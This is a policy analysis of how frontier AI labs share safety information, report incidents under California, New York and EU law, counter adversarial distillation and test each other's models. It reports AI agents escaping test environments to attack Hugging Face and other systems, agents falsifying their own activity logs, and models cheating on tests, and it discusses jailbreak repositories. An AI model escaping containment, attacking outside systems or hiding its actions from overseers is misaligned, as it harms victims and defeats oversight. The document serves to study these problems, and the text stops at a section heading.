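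The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defends this narrow scope on practical grounds. When the subject is specific, each company can involve the teams that work on it, and those teams receive information they can act on. A vague mandate can lead members to send too much material of little value, and to leave important information unsent because nobody is assigned to receive it. Meserole likewise wants such channels to favour useful signals over volume.

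Some safety information doesn't clearly fit any of the agreement's three categories. For example, if a lab discovers that its model encourages delusions in vulnerable users, that danger probably falls outside all three. The lack of a category for near misses is more awkward, because the Forum itself argues that voluntary sharing suits them better than formal incident reports do. Under the agreement, a member can share a near miss only if it also reveals a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern.

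Sharing is voluntary, so members may keep even information within the agreement's scope to themselves. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late. The Forum lists "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern, so a member could have warned the others privately much sooner, but it is not public whether any did.

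### Members and intermediaries

The Forum started with its own members because they build the most advanced models and work most directly on fixing them. A small group can also build trust more easily, and fewer people can leak what it shares. But attackers can use a company outside the group without the group noticing. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, though it has not named them.

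The members then have to decide whether to exchange information directly or through a central body. Six labs that deal with each other directly need 15 relationships (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and twelve labs need 66. With a central body, each lab needs only one. The central body can also check that a report is within the agreed scope before passing it on.

An intermediary can also conceal who sent a report. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and security sector, recommends using established sharing centres to anonymise sources. This works much better in a large group than in the Forum, because a recipient in a 500-member centre knows only that a report came from one of 499 others, while a Forum member knows it came from one of five others. The wording of a jailbreak may also reveal whose model it was written for.

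Intermediaries also have drawbacks. *Service Models for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns that an intermediary can lose or misrepresent information that does not fit its data format. This is a particular risk for AI because a jailbreak may work only after a long conversation or when the model has access to certain tools. If the intermediary records only the final prompt, other labs may test it, see it fail and wrongly conclude that their models are safe.

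It also matters whether the organisation handling the shared information is independent of the labs. MITRE's *National Cyber Feed Implementation Recommendations* (2024) proposes that an independent, non-governmental organisation combine security data from the main US cloud providers. The organisation would keep the providers' sensitive data from the public and send usable warnings to federal agencies. The Forum does a similar job for AI labs but depends on the industry for support. This dependence is not a serious problem when the Forum passes on a jailbreak, but it would be if the Forum had to decide whether a member had broken the rules.

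Direct exchange is better suited to work that needs close access to a particular model. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. An intermediary would add little here, since both companies would know whose model they were testing. If one lab found a jailbreak in the other's model, the Forum could still warn its remaining members once the two labs had agreed on what to tell them.

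### Confidentiality and permitted use

Organizations usually sign a contract first to keep shared information confidential. For example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) exchanges threat information with large technology companies under non-disclosure agreements, according to NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships*. INSA also recommends secure portals or encrypted data feeds.

Cybersecurity organisations commonly label the information they share using the Traffic Light Protocol, which CISA recommends in a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. Red means that only the people who received the information may see it. Amber allows them to pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, green to the wider security community, and clear to anyone.

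If a policy manager receives a jailbreak marked red, the strictest label, the engineer who could block it may never see it. Amber is more useful but gives more people access, and a leak could be serious because attackers could use a collection of jailbreaks. The Forum says its members exchange information confidentially but doesn't say how many employees at each company can see it.

The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses.

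| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures before an attack or accident |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
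| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Improve internal safety policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

The list of permitted uses does not include product marketing or training a model simply to make it more capable. A lab that learns of a rival's weakness therefore has no permission to tell the rival's customers about it.

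The restrictions are harder to apply to training and research. Suppose Lab A reports that its model can find software flaws on its own when it has a certain set of tools. Lab B may use this to design a safety test, but it has to explain the tools to its researchers when it gives them the test. Those researchers then know how to make their own model better at finding flaws. They cannot forget this when they return to ordinary product work, and nobody outside Lab B can easily tell where a later improvement came from.

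### Protecting intellectual property

Labs should start protecting their intellectual property before they send anything. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property, but it has not explained how. An agreement could let the sender keep ownership and license recipients only for permitted uses. Labs could also share only what the recipient needs. For example, to warn others about a jailbreak, a lab can usually send the prompt and describe the harmful result without revealing how it trained the model.

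Customer data needs similar care. Labs could check whether the same suspicious customer has accounts with all of them by turning each payment detail or internet address into a fixed code, known as a hash, and comparing the codes. Hashing alone protects data badly when there are few possible originals. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can hash every one and find the address that matches a given code. The labs would need a stronger method, such as adding a secret key that the recipients do not have and letting a neutral party compare the codes.

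### When a member breaks the terms

The Forum has not said what happens if a member leaks information or uses it for a purpose outside the list. An agreement of this kind could suspend the member's access, expel it, require it to delete the material or let the injured lab claim damages. Each remedy requires proof of the breach. To trace leaks, the intermediary could record who opened each file and give every recipient a slightly different copy. Neither measure would catch a lab that used an idea without copying the file.

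Expelling a lab also harms the remaining members, because they lose the information it would have shared and a major developer ends up outside the group. Suspending a lab's access to the most sensitive material for a fixed period is a more believable threat, because the other members lose less by carrying it out.

Sharing is voluntary, so a lab can receive reports without ever sending one. Suppose the sender of a report loses 2 points in effort and embarrassment, and each of the other five labs gains 1 point. The group gains 3 points overall, but the sender is 2 points worse off. If every lab sends one report, each gains 5 points from the others' reports and loses 2 by sending its own, so it ends up 3 points ahead. A lab that sends nothing while the others continue gains the full 5.

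The Forum could counter this by reserving some material for members that contribute. But it would have to judge the quality of contributions, or labs would get access by submitting trivial reports.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in the three categories. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A lab can run a repository of jailbreaks against each new model to see which attacks still work. The repository gives less protection against new attacks, and a model trained too closely on it may block those exact prompts but miss slight variations.

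The Forum also used shared information to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The resources include datasets for testing models and documents on how models should respond. Common practice is particularly useful here because a determined user who is refused by five labs can still get a dangerous answer from a sixth.

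Besides the trial with other developers, the Forum planned to build more channels to governments and industry and to distribute tools too sensitive to publish. By May 2026 it was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Outsiders cannot check that claim. The Forum has not said how many items its members shared, how many came from each company or how quickly they arrived. It gives no example of a member stopping an attack because of another member's warning. Some secrecy is reasonable, but totals would reveal very little to attackers. The Forum could publish the number of reports, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and the proportion that were new to recipients and led to a fix. It could also measure how often the shared jailbreaks succeeded before and after members received them. The evidence so far shows that members have used the channel,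 but not how much safer it has made their models.

### The exchange on adversarial distillation

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs often do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when a company breaks a competitor's terms to collect its models' outputs.

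Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of carrying out such attacks on its Claude models. Together they allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
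| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools and computers, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for roughly 80%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

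The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. Some accounts shared payment methods and acted at the same times, and some sent thousands of variations of the same request. The developers also bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

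Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical evidence. In some cases, companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms confirmed Anthropic's conclusion. This confirmation matters because Anthropic has not published the underlying data, but the companies that provided it may share Anthropic's commercial interest in the result.

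Each company sees a different part of a campaign. A lab can see the prompts and accounts on its own service but not what a banned customer does next at a rival. A cloud provider may see one customer using several labs' models, and a reseller sees requests before it divides them among the labs. Newsday reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to looking for needles in an enormous haystack. He thought sharing information between labs could help.

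A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that in a normal week, about 100 new accounts at each lab reach their usage limit on their first day, and that this number varies by about 10. A distiller then adds 15 such accounts at each of three labs. A single lab sees 115, which would happen by chance about one week in 15, so it may well ignore the increase. Together, the labs see 345 instead of the expected 300. Random variations partly cancel out, so the total normally varies by only about 17 (√300). An excess of 45 would happen by chance about one week in 200.

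Pooling counts across labs helps catch a distiller (someone who trains a model on another model's outputs) only if the distiller uses several labs' models and the labs all count the same thing. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one lab wrongly flags a research group and the others rely on its judgement, the group could lose access to every leading model at once.

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' version of the report, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed. Distillation through fraudulent accounts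 fits the Forum's definition of a threat because it involves unauthorised access.

The US government soon encouraged the companies to do more. In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with companies and help them "to better coordinate", as Defense One (2026) reported. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models: the three Anthropic had already accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists the agencies' advice to American labs, which includes comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

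SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects that competing labs have no established mechanism for sharing threats and that the agencies did not say who should organise it. This overlooks the Frontier Model Forum, though the Forum can only partly fill that role because it does not include every company involved. xAI, whose Grok is among the models the agencies identified as targets, is not a member. Neither are the resellers, some of which profit from the traffic the labs want to stop.

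The agencies also advise labs to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. Labs should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but they first have to identify these users, and an evaluator that sends thousands of similar questions can look much like a distiller. If a lab secretly gave an evaluator worse answers, the evaluator's published results would not reflect the model that ordinary customers use.

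### Safety or commercial interest

The labs have an obvious commercial interest in preventing unauthorised distillation. US officials estimate that it costs billions of dollars in lost profit each year, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so customers can run them on their own computers, often for less than the American companies charge. In October 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill for federal guidance on distillation. One sponsor argued that staying ahead is extremely expensive for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

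Anthropic and Meserole both argue that distillation is a safety risk because it gives a developer abilities sooner than it would otherwise have acquired them, but does not carry over the original model's safeguards. They add that if the developer publishes the new model's weights, anyone can misuse it with no company monitoring its use.

The second step is plausible. Some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, so a distiller doesn't copy them by collecting the outputs. A distiller can also delete refusals from its training data. However, this shows only that a developer that distills a model has to build its own safeguards, as it would after training a model without distillation.

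The first step needs more evidence. When Bloomberg published its report, the labs had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation. The targets Anthropic lists are mainly reasoning, coding and tool use. These skills could help with cyberattacks, but they are also what Anthropic's customers pay for. Meserole cites a report that attackers have used DeepSeek, which shows that people misuse the model but not that distillation made it dangerous. A better test would compare a developer's models from before and after a known distillation campaign, on both dangerous tasks and refusals.

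Fortune (2026) also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Chinese state media saw the labs' cooperation as a sign of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026).

The exchange probably serves both a commercial and a safety interest, but the evidence for the commercial one is stronger. Blocking a fraudulent account protects revenue and may also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, so the labs' behaviour does not show which motive matters more to them. Distillation is also an unusually easy subject for cooperation, because outsiders cause the loss, every member benefits from stopping them, and reporting an attack suggests that a lab's model is worth copying. Reporting a serious failure of its own safeguards does not help a lab's reputation in this way, so the success of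 this exchange would be weak evidence that labs will share more embarrassing information.

### The comparison with cybersecurity centres

The Forum's channel resembles an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where companies in one sector exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Banks, hospitals and water companies have ISACs. For example, in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), WaterISAC sent its members the three agencies' advisory on distillation, with a "clear" label, two days after the agencies published it. Its analyst explained that the advice was mainly for AI developers, but that water companies could ask their AI suppliers how they detect account abuse.

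Water companies can share threats and weaknesses more easily than AI labs because they do not compete by having better defences. A utility loses no customers by helping another block an attack, whereas AI labs sell the systems they are trying to protect. Fixes are also harder for labs to share. Companies that use the same software can all install the same update, but each lab has to adapt its own model or filters to a new jailbreak.

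Cybersecurity companies also have a law for this purpose. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to companies that monitor their systems and exchange information about digital threats. Congress has recently extended the law for short periods, with one extension running only to 30 January 2026, according to FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington. As of mid-November, the law was due to expire in December. This uncertainty makes it harder for companies to invest in permanent systems. The law also suits lists of attackers' accounts better than a test showing that a model can help design a virus.

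Existing government channels have a similar gap. CISA's January 2025 playbook invites AI companies to report attacks on their systems but excludes AI safety concerns that involve risks to human life, health, property or the environment (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*). A company could use that channel to report stolen model weights but not evidence that the model helps with biological weapons, whereas the Forum's agreement covers both.

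In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, the AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership and wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts. Andersen's remarks were still the newest item in CyberScoop's collection of stories about the centre that July. The September advisory called for more sharing but named no organiser, which also suggests that the AI-ISAC had not started work by then.

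Some potential participants doubt that a new centre is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's own centre, argues for using existing bodies in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole also thinks that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than creating new ones. A new centre could displace both IT-ISAC and the organisation Meserole runs, but the point about trust is reasonable, since companies are slow to share secrets with people they do not know. The main reason to create a new centre is that, if it were open to the whole industry, it could include xAI, smaller developers, cloud platforms and perhaps some resellers, though it would have to give them different levels of access.

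In July 2026 the government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. It collects and checks the flaws, removes duplicates and helps software makers distribute repairs. If Claude finds a flaw in a hospital's database software, Gold Eagle can tell the software's maker, but a jailbreak that makes Claude attack the hospital is a flaw in the AI model and belongs in the Forum's channel. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that companies considering joining Gold Eagle still have questions about liability and confidentiality.

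## Reporting accidents to other labs, governments and the public

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its members warn each other about dangers but does not require them to report accidents. Some laws do require reports, but only of accidents that meet a strict definition. In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computers during tests. None of the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer had to be reported under California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

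### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which every participant both gives and receives safety knowledge, usually before anything has gone wrong. An incident report is a formal notice that a company sends to an authority, usually because the law requires it, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response means containing an accident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The lab's technical, legal and security staff normally lead the response, often under time pressure and before they know all the facts.

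One accident can call for response, reporting and sharing. Suppose a lab's agent gets into a hospital's computers during a test. The lab responds by stopping the agent and helping the hospital restore its records. It reports the accident by notifying the state, and it shares information by telling other labs what kind of test went wrong so that they can check their own.

A lab that reports accidents well to one audience may still report them poorly to others. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not ensure that the authority receiving the reports has the staff or skills to act on them. Its definition of reporting also excludes notices to victims and the public, although most of what outsiders know about the accidents of 2026 comes from public statements.

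### Why a broad duty can reduce sharing

A reporting law can weaken the trust that voluntary sharing depends on. Suppose an engineer tells other labs about a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the law covers near misses, the message shows that the company knew about a reportable event by a certain date. The company's lawyers will then want to check every such message, and engineers will send fewer of them. The Forum therefore wants legislators to define reportable incidents narrowly.

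A broad duty to report can also make the important reports harder to find. Suppose a narrow rule produces 10 reports a year, of which two reveal a serious danger, and a broad rule produces 200, of which six do. An agency with time to investigate 40 reports would find both of the serious ones under the narrow rule. Under the broad rule, if it picked 40 at random, it would find 1.2 on average. It could do much better if companies first sent a few lines about each event and the agency used these to choose which events to investigate.

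The Forum represents companies that would have to file these reports, so it has an interest in keeping the reporting duty narrow. Its concern about trust also explains little of what happened in 2026. California's law was already narrow, so labs had little reason to fear that a private warning would trigger it, yet some accidents stayed out of public view for months. The labs may have warned each other privately. They also had to worry about lawsuits, which a narrow reporting law does not prevent.

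Legislators could specify that warning another lab is not an admission of fault. The European Commission treats official reports this way, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### What the laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, as one way to meet a binding duty |
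| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline starts when the company | Discovers the incident | Determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

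California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The text, in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
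- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The act defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

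Stealing the weights of a leading model is therefore a reportable incident only if someone gets hurt. The act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition that also covers theft causing only property damage.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports too, through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries might let the state learn of a danger before it causes an incident.

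A developer of that size faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for them. This weakens the law for new developers, which may train a very large model before they earn much money.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the governor has signed it. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's. The clock starts once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company cannot easily postpone the deadline by prolonging an investigation. Repeat violations can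 cost large developers up to $3 million each. The state can also issue rules that require more information after an incident, which could make up for a short first report.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to report accidents involving general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, roughly those powerful enough to affect society as a whole. Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or show compliance another way. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

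The code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. One reason to set a shorter deadline for a breach than for a death is that a breach can spread to other victims while the authorities wait for a report. The deadlines apply even if the company only reasonably suspects that the model was involved, directly or indirectly.

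The EU also asks for much more detail than the American states do. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes a standard form for these reports. Companies can submit their analysis of root causes after the first report, which largely answers the Forum's objection that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must explain the cause before they have found it. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but they must include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to a serious incident.

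None of the three requires a lab to tell other labs about an accident. California may pass reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it exempts them from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. By the time a summary appears, another lab with the same fault in its tests may already have had the same accident. The Frontier Model Forum could pass on warnings faster, but it said in slides for a May 2026 workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

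### The attack on Hugging Face and California's threshold

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face told the public first, disclosing on 16 July a break-in that had involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, as KQED reported. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

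If the attack had been reportable in all three places and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. Its voluntary statement came before all three deadlines, so for this accident the definition of a reportable incident mattered far more than the deadline.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack had caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could have applied. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.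 They thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest to meet, since the attack was far less serious than one that could kill dozens of people.

Later evidence makes it more likely that the agents were deceptive. On 26 August, 16 days after California's official spoke, the non-profit METR published an investigation which found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The question of catastrophic risk remains open, but the case shows the main weakness of the definition, which is that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether it has to report anything. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information.

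The EU code would be easier to apply because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and covers incidents throughout a model's life. A company would not first have to decide whether the model was being deceptive. However, the attack took place about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

Arnold and Llerena propose that governments require brief reports of a much wider range of events, including cases of model theft and loss of control that cause no harm, and keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They would also allow companies to combine and anonymise some reports. This answers the Forum's concerns better than a narrow reporting duty alone, because a short notice takes little effort to write and an agency can ask for more when an event looks serious. Less urgent reports could wait until the company has contained the accident.

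OpenAI now wants a stronger law too. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help labs discover accidents, but the state would not learn about them unless it also widened the definition of a reportable incident. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

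### How long disclosure took in 2026

The table compares the attack on Hugging Face with four other cases from 2026. The last column shows the number of days from OpenAI's public statement of 21 July, which helps readers judge whether one lab's disclosure led others to act.

| Incident | When it happened | First disclosure | Delay | Days after OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 3 and 8 days after the attack ended | 0 |
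| OpenAI's agents and a Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days | 51 |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | 9 |
| Meta's incident | Before August | 5 August | Unclear | 15 |
| Google's incident | A test in May | About 19 September | About 111 to 141 days | About 60 |

Anthropic and Google have ranges because only the month is known. All the delays run from the event, whereas legal deadlines run from its discovery. A long delay may therefore mean that a lab kept an accident quiet, did not notice it at first, or both.

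Even the date of discovery can be hard to establish. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, but Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Counted from May, its public statement came at least 51 days later. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, said it was an open question what OpenAI knew and when. If a law's reporting deadline starts at discovery, companies have a reason not to look hard for accidents, unless the law also requires them to monitor their models.

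Other accidents may have stayed secret for longer. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to an incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website in May. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he said that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* does not explain how he counted them, so the number could include many minor events.

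The lawsuit also shows why companies might hesitate to disclose accidents. It accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California sued over an accident that OpenAI had no duty to report. A spokesperson for OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major lab had found. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, as long as reporting stayed voluntary, open companies would face more scrutiny than secretive ones. But the lawsuit concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, and a company that hid such an accident could expect worse consequences if the victim or a journalist found out.

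Public disclosure has benefits that a confidential report to the state lacks. OpenAI said it published its preliminary findings to help defenders understand the attack, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Outside researchers then asked how hard it had been for the agents to escape and whether the instructions had encouraged them to. Fuller reports followed 36 days later. Publishing in two steps warns others early and gives the lab time to remove details that would help someone repeat the attack.

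### Whether earlier warnings would have prompted checks

A lab that hears about another lab's accident must decide whether to search its own past tests for something similar. Suppose a search costs $200,000 in staff time, and finding a hidden breach early saves $5 million. The search is worthwhile if the chance of finding a breach is above 4%. A general warning that agents sometimes misbehave might raise the lab's estimate of that chance from 1% to 2%, which is not enough. News that a rival's agents had broken into another company during the same kind of test might raise the estimate to 20%.

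The order of events in July fits this. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face published its notice, and OpenAI's statement described the notice first and its own investigation second. Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's statement, and Meta followed six days later. If the statement prompted both companies to search their records, an earlier statement would probably have led them to search sooner. But they may already have known about the incidents, and OpenAI's statement may only have made them easier to admit.

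Other evidence suggests that warnings have less effect. METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, but this general warning did not prevent that summer's accidents. Google confirmed its incident about 60 days after OpenAI's statement, by which time Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed theirs. The Medicare case is stronger evidence. OpenAI knew more about the Hugging Face attack than anyone else, yet it took another 51 days to tell the government about an incident that had happened before that attack. Either OpenAI needed weeks to find the incident in its own records, or it found the incident sooner and waited. A rival with only a short warning could hardly have been expected to do better.

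How much a warning could have helped also depends on when Anthropic noticed its breaches. If it had noticed the first one at once and told other labs within five days, they would have known by 5 May at the latest. OpenAI would then have had at least 44 days to check its tests before the Medicare incident and 67 before the attack on Hugging Face. But if Anthropic found its breaches only in July, faster sharing would have made no difference to either case, while better monitoring in April might have.

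Earlier warnings would probably have led some labs to check, especially if they had included the type of test and what to look for. The best opportunity may have been at Meta and Google, whose cases both involved Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models. When a contractor finds a fault in one client's test, it knows which other clients have a similar arrangement and can warn them the same day. Confidentiality clauses could prevent this, so labs' contracts should let a testing company tell its other clients about a safety fault without naming the affected lab.

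## Running joint research and tests

Besides warning each other about known faults, labs can look for new ones together, by testing each other's models or by doing research with a safety group. The best-documented attempt took place in June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both labs published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

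### Planning a joint project

Partners first need a question they can discuss without revealing how they build their models. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to study propensities, or what a model tries to do when it has the chance. A tester can find out whether a model will help a user plan a crime without knowing anything about its training. More ambitious projects need closer contact. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs could pool computing power for safety work or build models together for testing, though he expects worries about competition law to discourage them.

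Next, they agree on access. If a filter outside the model stops every dangerous question, the tester can't learn how the model itself would respond. Both companies therefore relaxed some of these filters for the tests. An agreement should list the accounts that get this treatment and the date when it ends, because an account without filters would be valuable to a thief. It should also cover what happens to the model's answers after the tests. Thousands of a rival's answers are useful for safety research, but they could also be used to distill the rival's model.

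The lab whose model is tested should see the results before the public does, so that it can correct mistakes in them and start fixing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings. A fixed review period, such as 30 days, would stop the lab from using the review to delay bad news.

Authorship is easier to settle if each side writes its own report. In a joint paper, competitors have to agree on every sentence about each other's products. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this by publishing separately on the same day. But readers then have to combine two sets of tests that do not match, and nobody is responsible for an overall verdict.

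The partners should also agree before testing begins on how to handle an embarrassing result. A sensible rule would let the tested lab correct errors and remove dangerous details, but not block publication. If either side has a veto, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found no problems or a bad result was suppressed. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to turn a biological agent into a weapon, but left the steps out of its report. However, the exchange also gave each company unflattering information about the other, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

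### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

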